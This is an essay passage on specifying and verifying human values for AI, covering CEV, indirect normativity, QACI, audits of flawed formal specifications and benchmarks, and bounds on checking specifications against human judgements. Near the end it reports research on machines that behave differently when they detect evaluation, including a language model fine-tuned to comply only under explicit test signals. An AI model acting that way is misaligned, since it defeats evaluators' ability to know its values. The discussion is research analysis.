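If values are too long to list, an indirect specification might still be short. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a formula for one:

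U(w) = how good I would judge the world w to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The formula fits on one line because "I" and "idealised process of reflection" stand for all the difficult parts. Any serious proposal has to specify what they refer to.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would satisfy his request but not what Yudkowsky calls his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everybody. Its definition is under 50 words long. An AI should act on what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

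1. Obtain a model of each person's mind, perhaps from a complete readout of the brain.
2. Work out what each person would want with better information and more time to think. Allow for desires that people reject in themselves. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, his volition does not include the murder.
3. Include the ways in which people would influence one another as they developed.
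4. Estimate how unpredictable each resulting wish is, how much it contradicts itself, and how hard it would be to explain to the person today.
5. Act where many people's wishes agree strongly. Demand less agreement for preventing something than for bringing something about.
6. If the wishes are too chaotic to work out, stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

Step 5 weighs preferences by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. But Yudkowsky gives no formula for this weighing, and he describes the procedure that turns a brain into a volition as "something complicated". He adds that giving a procedure this name does not make it work, since someone could give the same name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets its waving leaves. The short part of CEV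 is an English sentence that refers to billions of brains, and nobody has written the procedure that connects the sentence to the brains.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to supply the missing precision. He didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains, the designers build a mathematical model of one human brain and describe an environment where that brain can reflect for centuries on what is good. The utility function U is whatever function the brain eventually writes down. Nobody could calculate U today, but the hope is that a powerful AI could approximate it.

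In this scheme, the instruction "run this brain in this environment and read its answer" is short, but the brain model is long. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so at a few bits each the model would be tens of terabytes, although much of that detail probably has no bearing on values. Nobody can tell by inspecting the model which utility function it will produce. Centuries of isolation might also drive the simulated person mad or lead them to some bizarre conviction. If we would call that outcome a failure, then the output of the process cannot be what we *mean* by human values. At best, the process is a good way of finding them. Christiano later acknowledged a more practical concern, that an AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

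In 2022, AI safety researcher Tamsin Leake proposed a scheme that needs no brain scan, the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI. Someone stores a distinctive file, the question, on a computer. After an interval in which they can think and do research, they store another file, the answer. The mathematical goal refers to what the answer *would have been* if the first file had contained a different question, such as a request for a utility function. The hypothetical person can ask further questions of the same kind, which allows much more reflection than a single interval.

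The two files serve the same purpose as the brain model, because they are distinctive enough to identify one place in the universe. The formula can be fairly compact, although it has to define what a possible world is, what it means for a file to occur in one, and what changes when somebody replaces the file. The long part is the description of the actual world around the computer, including the person sitting at it, which the AI has to infer from evidence. Someone checking the formula would therefore have to judge three definitions from philosophy and physics as well as the person's character.

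### A verified scientist

Some people have suggested verifying a program that learns what human values are, rather than specifying the values in advance. In an early online discussion of Friendly AI, a participant with experience in software testing and program proofs asked how anyone could check an AI that claimed to read people's values from their brains. The AI might report that you want something you are sure you don't want, either because you are wrong about yourself or because the program has a bug.

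The same participant then suggested a possible answer, which is that programmers could write a simple program that is a good scientist and prove that it meets its specification. The program would design the brain scanner and run the psychological experiments, and people would only need to spot-check its findings. Arbital's entry offers some support because it argues that truth-finding, unlike value, has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence. For example, brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes later discovered general relativity.

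In another discussion, someone went further and claimed that a formally specified procedure for learning people's values would by definition be right about the people it studied. Others replied that the procedure could rest on a faulty assumption or take a slightly wrong step that looked justified, and that its bad conclusions would then also count as right by definition.

The reply is correct, and it applies to the scientist as well. A proof could show that the program draws the conclusions its evidence supports, but those conclusions can still be false if the evidence is misleading. Even if the program learned every fact about how a smoker's brain produces both the craving for a cigarette and the wish to quit, it would still need a rule for deciding which counts as the smoker's values. Physics and neuroscience do not provide that rule, so the programmers would have to write it, and it would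 become part of the trusted base. They would also need rules about how the program may learn, because a good scientist with no other instructions might manipulate millions of social-media feeds to see how people react.

### People as a legacy system

An engineer who specialises in large verification projects has given another reason to keep humans out of a specification. Software engineers dread *legacy systems*, old and complicated programs that nobody fully understands but that new software has to work with. The engineer argues that humans are an extreme case of a legacy system, because no evolutionary pressure favoured values that are easy to describe in code. A complicated specification tends to require a complicated program, and the proof then has to deal with both.

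The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the specification. For example, a phone company might offer call waiting, which beeps when a second call arrives, and call forwarding, which sends calls elsewhere when the line is busy. Each service has a clear specification, but the two conflict when a second call arrives. With N concerns, there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so a proof must cover on the order of N² cases. The 18 groups on Frankena's list make 153 pairs, and a list of 1,000 concerns would make 499,500.

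These numbers are only a rough guide. Programmers avoid most such cases by dividing a program into modules that cannot interfere with each other, so the work grows roughly in proportion to N. Human values are harder to separate. Whether honesty is kind often depends on who is asking and what they have just lost, so three or more concerns can interact at once, and even N² may be too low an estimate of the work.

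Indirect specifications avoid part of this work. Proving that an AI pursues the output of Christiano's simulated brain doesn't require examining how the brain weighs honesty against kindness. But proving that the *outcome* will be good requires accounting for every interaction in the brain. The engineer hopes to move models of people out of the top specification and into the proof, just as verifying several layers together moved the definition of the programming language. That requires a top specification that leaves humans out, and it is not obvious that a good one exists.

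### Can harm be specified completely?

The arguments so far would make a specification of values difficult. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove something stronger, that no system can contain a complete specification of harm if harm is defined outside it. Let O be the truth about whether a situation is harmful and S the specification. The *entropy* H(O) is the average number of bits needed to settle the matter. The *mutual information* I(O; S) is the number of those bits that the specification supplies. Young's theorem is that

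I(O; S) < H(O).

The proof sketch has two steps. First, O contains information that the specification lacks, because O is external to it. Second, a complete specification would lack no information, so none can exist.

The first step assumes what the theorem is meant to prove. By a standard identity, I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S), where H(O | S) is the uncertainty about O that remains after somebody reads the specification. The theorem is therefore equivalent to the claim that some uncertainty always remains, and calling O "external" doesn't establish this. Suppose an umpire decides a rule by tossing a coin in private and then writes the result in the rulebook. The decision was made outside the rulebook and had one bit of entropy, and the rulebook now contains that bit. A customer's idea of a sorted list also exists outside the specification, but a couple of clauses capture it completely.

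A defender of complete specification can thus reject the premise that anything defined outside the specification must contain something the specification lacks. Young acknowledges that the proof relies on debatable assumptions about external reference.

Young's discussion of ambiguity is more persuasive, though it doesn't show that the meanings of an ambiguous word are impossible to specify. If half of all people count emotional distress as harm and the other half count only physical injury, the word "harm" has one bit of what Young calls *semantic entropy*. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment when semantic entropy is above zero. But programmers can choose one of the two meanings and specify it exactly, as they can with "remove duplicates". They would then have to justify the choice to everyone who meant the other thing, which is a serious political problem that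 more mathematics would not solve.

Someone could also accept that every specification of harm is incomplete but deny that this makes it unsafe. Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety, where a lower ratio means more danger. A rule that forbids every action scores zero because it supplies no information about which actions are harmful, yet a machine that obeyed it would do nothing. The ratio also ignores how bad each mistake is. A specification could score close to 1 and still omit one rare kind of harm, such as starting a pandemic.

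### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that optimising an AI towards a formal statement of values cannot, by itself, keep it aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. This applies whether people wrote the statement or a machine learned it. His argument draws on philosophy instead of information theory, combining the is-ought gap, value pluralism and an extended version of the frame problem. He grants that such methods are useful in practice.

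The *is-ought gap* is David Hume's observation that facts alone never imply what ought to be done. If someone picks option A over option B, they may be acting on a deep conviction, following a whim or misunderstanding the question, and the record of the choice is the same in every case. This is a good objection to reading values directly off behaviour, but a specification can include an "ought" as a premise, for example that machines should do what people would want on reflection. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the gap, because somebody has to justify the premise. That is true of every specification, even one for a sorting program, since no fact about lists implies that a customer ought to have them sorted. A defender of short specifications can therefore deny that a specification must be derived from data, and accept that its premises have to be defended by argument.

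*Value pluralism*, which Spizzirri takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, is the view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If that is right, no utility function can represent them. Suppose you cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine. If the two had equal utility, a slightly higher salary for the musician would make you prefer music. Many people still could not rank them, and no assignment of numbers to the options can reproduce that.

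This would undermine much current practice. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the main methods of learning from human preferences all assume that a reward or utility function describes those preferences well. But a specification need not be a utility function. It can leave some options unranked, or only separate permitted outcomes from forbidden ones. Spizzirri objects that a machine must eventually act, and that to choose between unranked options it must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a human every time. A defender can answer that an arbitrary choice is harmless when every remaining option is acceptable. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between music and medicine betrays neither value. This answer fails when every option sacrifices something important, and Berlin thought such cases occur.

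The *frame problem* was originally about how a reasoning program can tell what an action leaves unchanged. Spizzirri extends it to values, arguing that an AI's own actions will create situations where the old concepts no longer fit. For example, designers might specify that an AI should be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later systems could then learn to give clear and convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. The specification would not settle whether "transparent" means clear or faithful, because the designers had not needed the distinction when they wrote it.

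This is the hardest of the three premises to reject. A defender can say that some concepts won't split in this way, since "the output is in order" will mean the same in a thousand years, but can't safely assume the same of consent or harm. A defender of an indirect specification has a better answer, because the people whose reflection it refers to could consider the new distinction when it arose. Spizzirri thinks that revising a specification as the world changes only turns a static trap into a moving one. He concedes that specifying a process instead of its results may partly escape the trap, but the process he has in mind is closer to bringing up a child than to simulating a philosopher. He also admits that verifying that the resulting values were genuine would be at least as hard as verifying values that somebody wrote down.

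## How often do short formal statements fail to say what was meant?

Even if a specification of values were short enough to read, people would still have to notice any mistakes in it, and nobody knows how well they would do. But programmers, mathematicians, cryptographers and lawyers also write short, exact statements of what somebody wants, and researchers have re-examined some of them for mistakes.

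### Program specifications

The "common elements" specification that experts rated strong accepted the empty list as a result. It required that if a number is in the result, then it is in both input lists, which is always true of an empty result. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes this by also requiring that any number in both inputs be in the result. Together with the ban on repeats, this leaves only [2, 3] and [3, 2] as acceptable answers for the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

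A specification that begins "for all x" often can't be run like a program. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) therefore proposed using symbolic reasoning to check whether a specification accepts a given input and output. Besides the missing half of "common elements", this kind of testing found three specifications that human reviewers had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copy-and-paste mistakes.

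Lahiri also describes a study in which 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. They were right 40% of the time on their own and 84% of the time with a tool called TiCoder. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to judge an output. For "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might have to judge whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has decided that repeats don't count, perhaps without having thought about repeats before. The study was small, and the developers approved examples instead of reading specifications, so the 84% doesn't measure how well people read specifications. The result does suggest that people can judge a particular case more easily than a general rule.

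Testing a specification against example outputs can still miss a serious mistake. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 350 Lean tasks to measure how well AI systems write specifications. They also wrote some faulty specifications to see which measurements would detect the faults. In one exercise, the program receives a whole number x and may return any larger whole number y. The test inputs are −1, 0 and 1, each with two correct outputs and two wrong ones.

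| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| none | y ≥ x | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| none | y = x + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| x > 0 | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| false for every x | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The specification in the bottom row has perfect scores for outputs but is worthless. A proof has to cover only the inputs that satisfy the precondition, and no input satisfies this one, so every program meets the specification, including one that always returns 7.

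How often AI systems make this mistake is unknown. Nair and colleagues tested specifications written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 357 of the 469 recorded failures came with explicit errors in the testing software, and the other 112 were not enough to show that the specification was wrong.

They did find a mistake in one of the human-curated reference specifications, which serve as the standard for judging others. The task was to compute the area of a triangle with base a and height h. The author evidently meant two rules: if a = 0, the area is 0, and if a ≠ 0, twice the area divided by a is h. But a pair of brackets is missing, so Lean applies both rules only when a = 0. For any triangle with a base longer than zero, the specification places no constraint on the answer, so 999 counts as a correct area for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. The specification that GPT-5.6 wrote for the same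 task correctly required the area to be half of a times h.

### Misstated mathematics

Mathematics should be an easy case because its terms have agreed definitions, its problems rarely take more than a few lines to state, and there is usually an English original to compare with the formal version.

miniF2F, one of the most popular tests of AI provers, contains 488 competition problems, each written in English and in Lean. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all of them by hand. They found that the two versions did not match for more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written, some because of a missing bracket. Far more often, the Lean version was too easy, for example because it left out part of the question or supplied an answer that contestants had to find.

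Some of these differences are harmless, but together they changed the results considerably. On half of the collection, the best combination of a translating system and a proving system solved 77.5% of the problems if the judges accepted every valid proof, but only 49.2% if they gave no credit for proofs of greatly simplified versions.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five such collections, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 were real defects. The versions overlap and many warnings are false alarms, so these counts are not error rates. Half of the 398 defects come from one collection that introduced results as axioms, which would let a prover cite a result instead of proving it.

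A formula that looks right on the page can mean something else in Lean, where 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and 2 / 0 equals 0. In one problem, N was supposed to be the smallest period of a repeating sequence, and the formal statement required that no smaller number be a period. But every sequence matches itself after a shift of zero places, so 0 counted as a smaller period. No N could satisfy the condition, and a prover can derive anything from an impossible assumption.

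Careful review reduces these mistakes but does not eliminate them. Formal Conjectures, a collection started at Google DeepMind, contains 7,559 statements, and people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors have fixed 291 misstatements so far. A later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their source. Seven of these were still valid problems and no easier than intended, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended.

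That 14% is probably the most useful figure available for short formal statements that experts have already read, although only 7% were unprovable or too weak. The sample included no open problems, and 43 of the 100 statements were simple tests or basic facts about definitions. Open problems may well be misstated more often, since nobody has a proof that would expose a missing assumption.

The people and programs that do the checking also make mistakes. One AI judge approved about 97% of the translations by a system called Herald, while Ospanov and colleagues approved about 66%. *Fyan* (2026) compared two AI judges on 300 pairs of statements that experts had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. The judges disagreed on 67 pairs, and the experts' labels showed the simpler judge to be right on 45 of them. After the labels were checked, it was right on only 24, so at least 21 labels must have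 changed.

### Proofs of the wrong problem

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand mathematical problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open to Aletheia, an AI system that answers in ordinary mathematical prose. An automatic filter kept 212 answers, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant.

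In most of the other 50 cases, Aletheia had not been given the website's conventions and used a different legitimate meaning of some technical term. A few problems contained copying mistakes, and in at least one case Erdős had misstated the problem in his own paper. The team spent longer investigating whether the answers addressed the intended problems, and whether somebody had already published them, than checking the mathematics.

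So 79% of the technically correct answers answered a different question from the one intended. The proportion of misstated problems on the website must be much lower. Misread problems are overrepresented among the successes because a misreading often makes a problem easy, and solvers succeed more often on easy problems.

The same thing can happen with formal proofs. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody to confirm that the formal statement was right 41 minutes into the forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the formal statement was weaker than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but the proof did not use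 it. Both accounts could be true, because a statement can be too weak for more than one reason.

Extra assumptions are easy to overlook when an AI writes both the statement and the proof. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes using GPT-5.6 Sol to translate almost all of the paper into Lean over eight days in the summer of 2026. On the second day, the translation exposed gaps in two arguments that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But when the translation was finished, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem still relied on extra assumptions, which the model had not derived from those in the paper. The proof checker could not detect this because it checks only that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions.

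### Security proofs and a speed limit

A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break a cryptographic scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. To write one, cryptographers have to define "break", including what an attacker can see and do. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* and later papers, the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argue that people read too much into such proofs, partly because the definitions can leave out attacks that matter in practice. They argue from particular cases, so their work doesn't give an error rate.

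Cryptographers proved that a close variant of the encryption in SSH, the standard way to log in to a distant computer, was secure. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson showed that an attacker could still sometimes recover small pieces of an SSH message. The proof treated each message as arriving whole, but a real SSH program decrypts the beginning first to find out how long the message is. An attacker who sends data a little at a time can learn something from when the program ends the connection. Machine-checking the proof would not have helped, because the mistake was in the description of the attacker.

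Programmers can implement the same law very differently when nobody has settled the details in advance. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate enforcement of the same speed limit. Each worked alone on a program that issued tickets based on a car's recorded speeds during one commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit.

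A speed limit is about as short and numerical as a law can be, but it still leaves a programmer to decide whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence or hundreds, and whether to ignore an excess of one mile an hour. Police officers use their judgement. One group of programmers received a more detailed specification that had gone through legal review. Their programs differed less because the specification had already settled many of these questions, though they still did not all agree.

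### How to catch a misstatement

A reviewer could have caught most of the mistakes in programs and mathematics by hand with a few questions:

- Does some useless output satisfy the specification? Trying the empty list exposes the fault in "common elements".
- Does any input satisfy all the assumptions? This question exposes the impossible precondition and the period that could not exist.
- What does the specification allow at zero, and in one ordinary case? Anyone who tries a wrong area for a small triangle will see that the reference accepts it.
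- Does every assumption in the formal version come from the original, and does every demand in the original appear in the formal version? This comparison found the extra assumptions in GPT-5.6's translation, and it would find the missing parts of competition problems.

Proof checkers can help catch some misstatements. Formal Conjectures encourages contributors who introduce a definition to prove simple facts that ought to follow from it. Such tests and basic facts make up 36% of the collection. AI provers also regularly try to prove and disprove the statements, and when one succeeds, inspection mostly reveals a misstatement. The integrity proof for seL4 similarly showed that a long specification implied something people could recognise as desirable. Such proofs can only check consequences that someone has thought of.

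AI reviewers work best as a filter. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for six kinds of mistake in 92 labeled problems. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mistakes, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so a person still had to check every flag.

Two people can also formalise the same request independently and then try to prove that each version implies the other. If the proof fails because the versions differ, they can ask whoever made the request what was meant. But a proof can also fail when the versions are equivalent. Nair and colleagues used an automatic search to compare AI-written specifications with reference specifications, and the best result was about four successes in 189 tasks. The search could not even prove that "the output is x + y" is equivalent to "the output minus x minus y is 0". Even when two versions are proved equivalent, both can be wrong, as they would be if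 two people faithfully formalised the problem that Erdős had misstated.

It also helps to write the statement before anyone has a proof. Formal Conjectures already contained the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, when a counterexample was announced. A formal proof then confirmed the counterexample against the existing statement, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof.

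Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest keeping some formal requirements secret from the developers of high-stakes AI systems, much as teachers keep exam questions secret. If a system meets every published requirement but fails a secret one, the published list left something out. They argue for this approach but have no data on how many omissions it would catch. A secret requirement also loses much of its value once developers learn it, because they can then design for it.

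### Why values are probably harder

The rates for programs and mathematics may seem too pessimistic for a specification of values, because many of the faulty statements were benchmark problems that few people had read closely. Many experts would presumably study a specification of values for years.

More attention would certainly help, but the audits count only mistakes that somebody noticed, so the 14 in Formal Conjectures is a lower bound. Those mistakes were fairly easy to notice, because an empty list of common elements is obviously wrong and a two-line proof of a famous open problem is suspicious. Mistakes in a specification of values might be much harder to recognise, especially if their consequences appear only in circumstances that nobody has experienced.

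A machine that acts on the specification would also search for whatever scores highest. If the specification overvalues some strange outcome, the search will tend to find it, just as Aletheia's successes tended to come from misread problems. A mistake that affects very few outcomes can therefore greatly change what the machine does.

Someone could usually settle what a program or problem was supposed to mean. When people tried to formalise Erdős Problem 978, about polynomial values not divisible by high powers, they found that the question needed several extra conditions. The Erdős Problems website now includes them. Erdős had died decades earlier, but mathematicians understood his aim well enough to repair the question.

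People may disagree about whether a specification of values needs repair. Suppose one implies that parents should give their own children no more help than they give strangers. Some readers would conclude that the specification was wrong, while others would think they had learned something about morality. An auditor would have to decide which readers were right before counting the errors.

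## Can a specification of values be checked against human judgements?

A specification of values would be the top layer of a verified system, so there would be nothing above it to prove it against. People could still compare its verdicts with their own. Once they had settled whose judgements count, so that the dispute about parents and strangers didn't start again with every question, the judges could consider one case after another, such as a doctor who lies to a dying man because his family asked her to, and check whether the specification gives the same verdict.

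### What brevity buys

Suppose a specification k bits long agrees with all of m judgements. It may be a good specification, or it may be a bad one that got lucky. We can work out how many judgements make luck an unlikely explanation:

1. Call a specification bad if it gives the wrong verdict in more than a fraction e of cases. The chance that it agrees with m independent judgements is less than (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em).
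2. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so there are at most 2^k bad specifications of that length. The chance that *any* of them agrees with every judgement is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most 2^k × exp(−em).
3. To keep this below a small number d, we need

m ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e.

With that many judgements, we can have confidence 1 − d that a k-bit specification agreeing with all of them is wrong in at most a fraction e of cases.

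Suppose we accept an error rate of 1% and a one-in-a-thousand chance that a bad specification gets through. A specification of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, then needs about 70,000 judgements, or about seven months of full-time work for one person making a judgement a minute. A specification of a million bits, roughly 20,000 words, needs about 69 million judgements, which would take that person about 600 years. One as long as the human genome needs over 400 billion, or about 50 from every person alive. Reducing the chance that a bad specification gets through to one in a billion adds only about 1,400 judgements, but reducing the error rate to 0.1% multiplies the total by ten.

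A specification's length matters here only because its writers may have seen the judgements while writing it. With 2^k candidates to choose from, they could find one that fits by accident. If they finish the specification before anyone collects the judgements, there is only one candidate, and 691 judgements are enough to check it, whatever its length. But if it fails and they revise it, they need a fresh set. A shorter specification therefore needs fewer judgements when people use the same ones to write it and to check it, but a team with plenty of fresh judgements could use a long one.

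The comparison also requires calculating the specification's verdicts. An indirect specification such as Christiano's can't be tested this way, because nobody can run the simulated brain to find out what it would say about the doctor.

### What the bound takes for granted

The calculation assumes that every judgement is correct. If the judges get one case in twenty wrong, even a perfect specification will disagree with about 3,500 of the 70,000 judgements and fail. We could tolerate some disagreement, but estimating its rate to within one percentage point for every 1,000-bit specification at once takes about 3.5 million judgements. Even then, we learn only how often a specification disagrees with the judges, who are sometimes wrong.

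The test cases must also be typical of the cases to which people will apply the specification. Judges who consider only cases from today's hospitals learn little about what it implies for people who can copy their own minds. Using AI may also change the values themselves, as Großmann points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). If people who deal with AI systems every day become more willing to let them act independently, earlier judgements will be out of date. Großmann takes shifting values as one reason to deny that alignment is well defined. A more modest conclusion is that a specification, like a census, can be accurate for a particular time but needs to be checked again later.

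### A driver's test

Testing values on random cases is inefficient if the values have a known structure. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) use such structure in *Value Alignment Verification* to ask far fewer questions. They aim for a "driver's test" that a person could give any robot to find out whether it acts on that person's values.

In this setting, a robot moves between the states of a small artificial world. A reward function gives each state a number, its reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a *discount factor* γ, such as 0.99, so later rewards count for less. The robot is aligned if, from every state, its choices earn as much as possible according to the *person's* reward function. It is ε-aligned if it never falls short of that maximum by more than ε.

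One test world is an island on a grid. The robot gains 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each ordinary square it crosses and 50 for each square of water. Two questions about which of two routes the robot prefers are enough to test any rational robot there. The answers show whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than enter the water.

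A few questions are enough because the robot and the person score routes by the same features, in this case the kinds of square, and can differ only in how they weight them. Each answer shows that the robot's weights satisfy a particular linear inequality. The person picks questions whose inequalities together rule out any weights that would lead to wrong choices. The robot can pass without having the same weights as the person. For example, if it doubles every reward, it still chooses the same routes.

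A more surprising theorem covers infinitely many worlds at once. It assumes that the person has a reward for every state and can build any test world they like. Two test worlds are enough:

1. Rescale the person's rewards so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1.
2. In both test worlds, give the robot two options in every other state. It can stay there for ever, or it can take a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst.
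3. In one world, set the chance of reaching the best state slightly below the current state's score, so that the robot should always stay. In the other world, set it slightly above the score, so that the robot should always gamble.

Suppose a person scores a state 0.6. A robot that refuses to trade that state for a 59.5% chance of the best state, but accepts a 60.5% chance, must score it between 0.595 and 0.605. If the robot's scores are this close to the person's for every state, and γ is 0.99, it can lose at most 1 point out of a possible 100. This is true in any world with the same states and rewards, whatever actions are available and whatever they do. Robots with a higher γ need a finer test, because small differences in reward add up over a longer future. With γ at 0.9999, the two gambles would have to be within 0.005 percentage points of 60% to keep the loss to 1 point.

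The number of queries stays at two however large the world is, but each query returns the robot's choice in every state, so a world with a million states requires about two million choices. The robot must also be rational, which here means that it always maximises some reward function. A robot that acts at random might pass by luck. If each question has two possible actions and only one is right, it will pass a 20-question test about once in a million attempts. Brown and colleagues prove that, as a result, nobody can verify exact alignment from a finite number of observed actions alone.

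The theorem is about verification, because the person compares the robot with a reward function they already have. To validate a specification of values, we could reverse the roles and ask people whether they would stay or gamble in each state, but they would have to make the two million choices, and make them rationally.

The paper also considers people who can't write their values down. In a driving simulator, a program collected preferences between pairs of trajectories and condensed them into a test. When the preferences came from a simulated person with an exact reward function, the best tests classified every robot correctly as aligned or misaligned, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was right 72% of the time. One pilot isn't enough to establish why accuracy was lower, but one obvious possibility is that people answered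 inconsistently.

### Telling values from mistakes

A specification of values should leave out people's mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a preference for short specifications doesn't separate the two, as it would if values were the simple part of human behaviour and mistakes made it complicated.

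They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Take the smoker who craves cigarettes and wishes to quit. A sensible explanation is that the smoker values health and has trouble resisting temptation. Three absurd explanations fit the behaviour equally well:

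- The smoker wants nothing at all, and has a planner that produces this behaviour regardless.
- The smoker is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, including trying to quit and failing.
- The smoker wants the opposite of everything they do, and always makes the worst possible choice.

More observation does not help, because explanations of these kinds can fit any behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Every explanation determines the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each absurd explanation is that description plus a few extra lines, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the details of the person's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people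 will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They do prove that adding two minus signs to any sensible explanation gives an opposite of about the same length, in which the person hates everything they seem to value and is correspondingly bad at avoiding it.

If a short specification agrees with 70,000 human judgements, that is good evidence that it will agree with the next one, whether or not that judgement is right. In surveys, question order affects what people say about their own values. If question order shifts the judges' answers in the same direction every time, a specification that fits those answers will reproduce the shift.

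Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People constantly interpret each other's behaviour and often agree, so they must share some *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a slip. Anyone who checks a specification against human judgements makes one such assumption, that calm and well-informed people mostly judge correctly. This is much more plausible than assuming that everything people do reflects what they want, but no collection of judgements can test it, so it becomes part of the trusted base.

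### Different values, same answers

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that a machine's values may remain unknown even if the judges are right and the machine agrees with them in every test. The theorem assumes that evaluators observe only a finite set of situations, that machines can respond to signs of being tested, and that there are two machines with different values that behave alike in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere. Each is then equally likely to produce any given test record, so no analysis of the records can tell the two apart.

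The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that two such machines exist, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal one. The assumption is easy to satisfy, though. In one example, evaluators test robots on 1,000 maps where guard rails always line a bridge over lava. One robot avoids lava everywhere, while another avoids it when there are plenty of guard rails but otherwise takes dangerous short cuts. The two behave identically in the tests but can differ in use, where only half the maps have rails. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model to comply when the context explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

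A written specification is easier to test than a machine, because a formula can't respond to signs of a test. Two formulas can still give the same results on every tested case and different results elsewhere, but very few short formulas will match thousands of human judgements by accident. Santos-Grueiro allows for constraints that determine what happens outside the tests, and a limit on length partly does this. A length limit doesn't help with a trained machine whose values nobody has written down, but making tests hard to recognise does. Santos-Grueiro shows that the less information a machine has about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and use.

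### Small errors and strong optimisers

Even a proven error rate of 1% gives little protection when a machine searches for the highest-rated outcome. Suppose the errors are bad outcomes that the specification rates above every good one. A machine that picks the highest-rated of ten random options then has about a 10% chance of picking one of them. With a hundred options the chance is 63%, and with a thousand it is more than 99.99%.

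If a machine considers a million options, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion to keep the chance of any error below 0.1%. Even for a 1,000-bit specification, the formula then requires 700 billion judgements.

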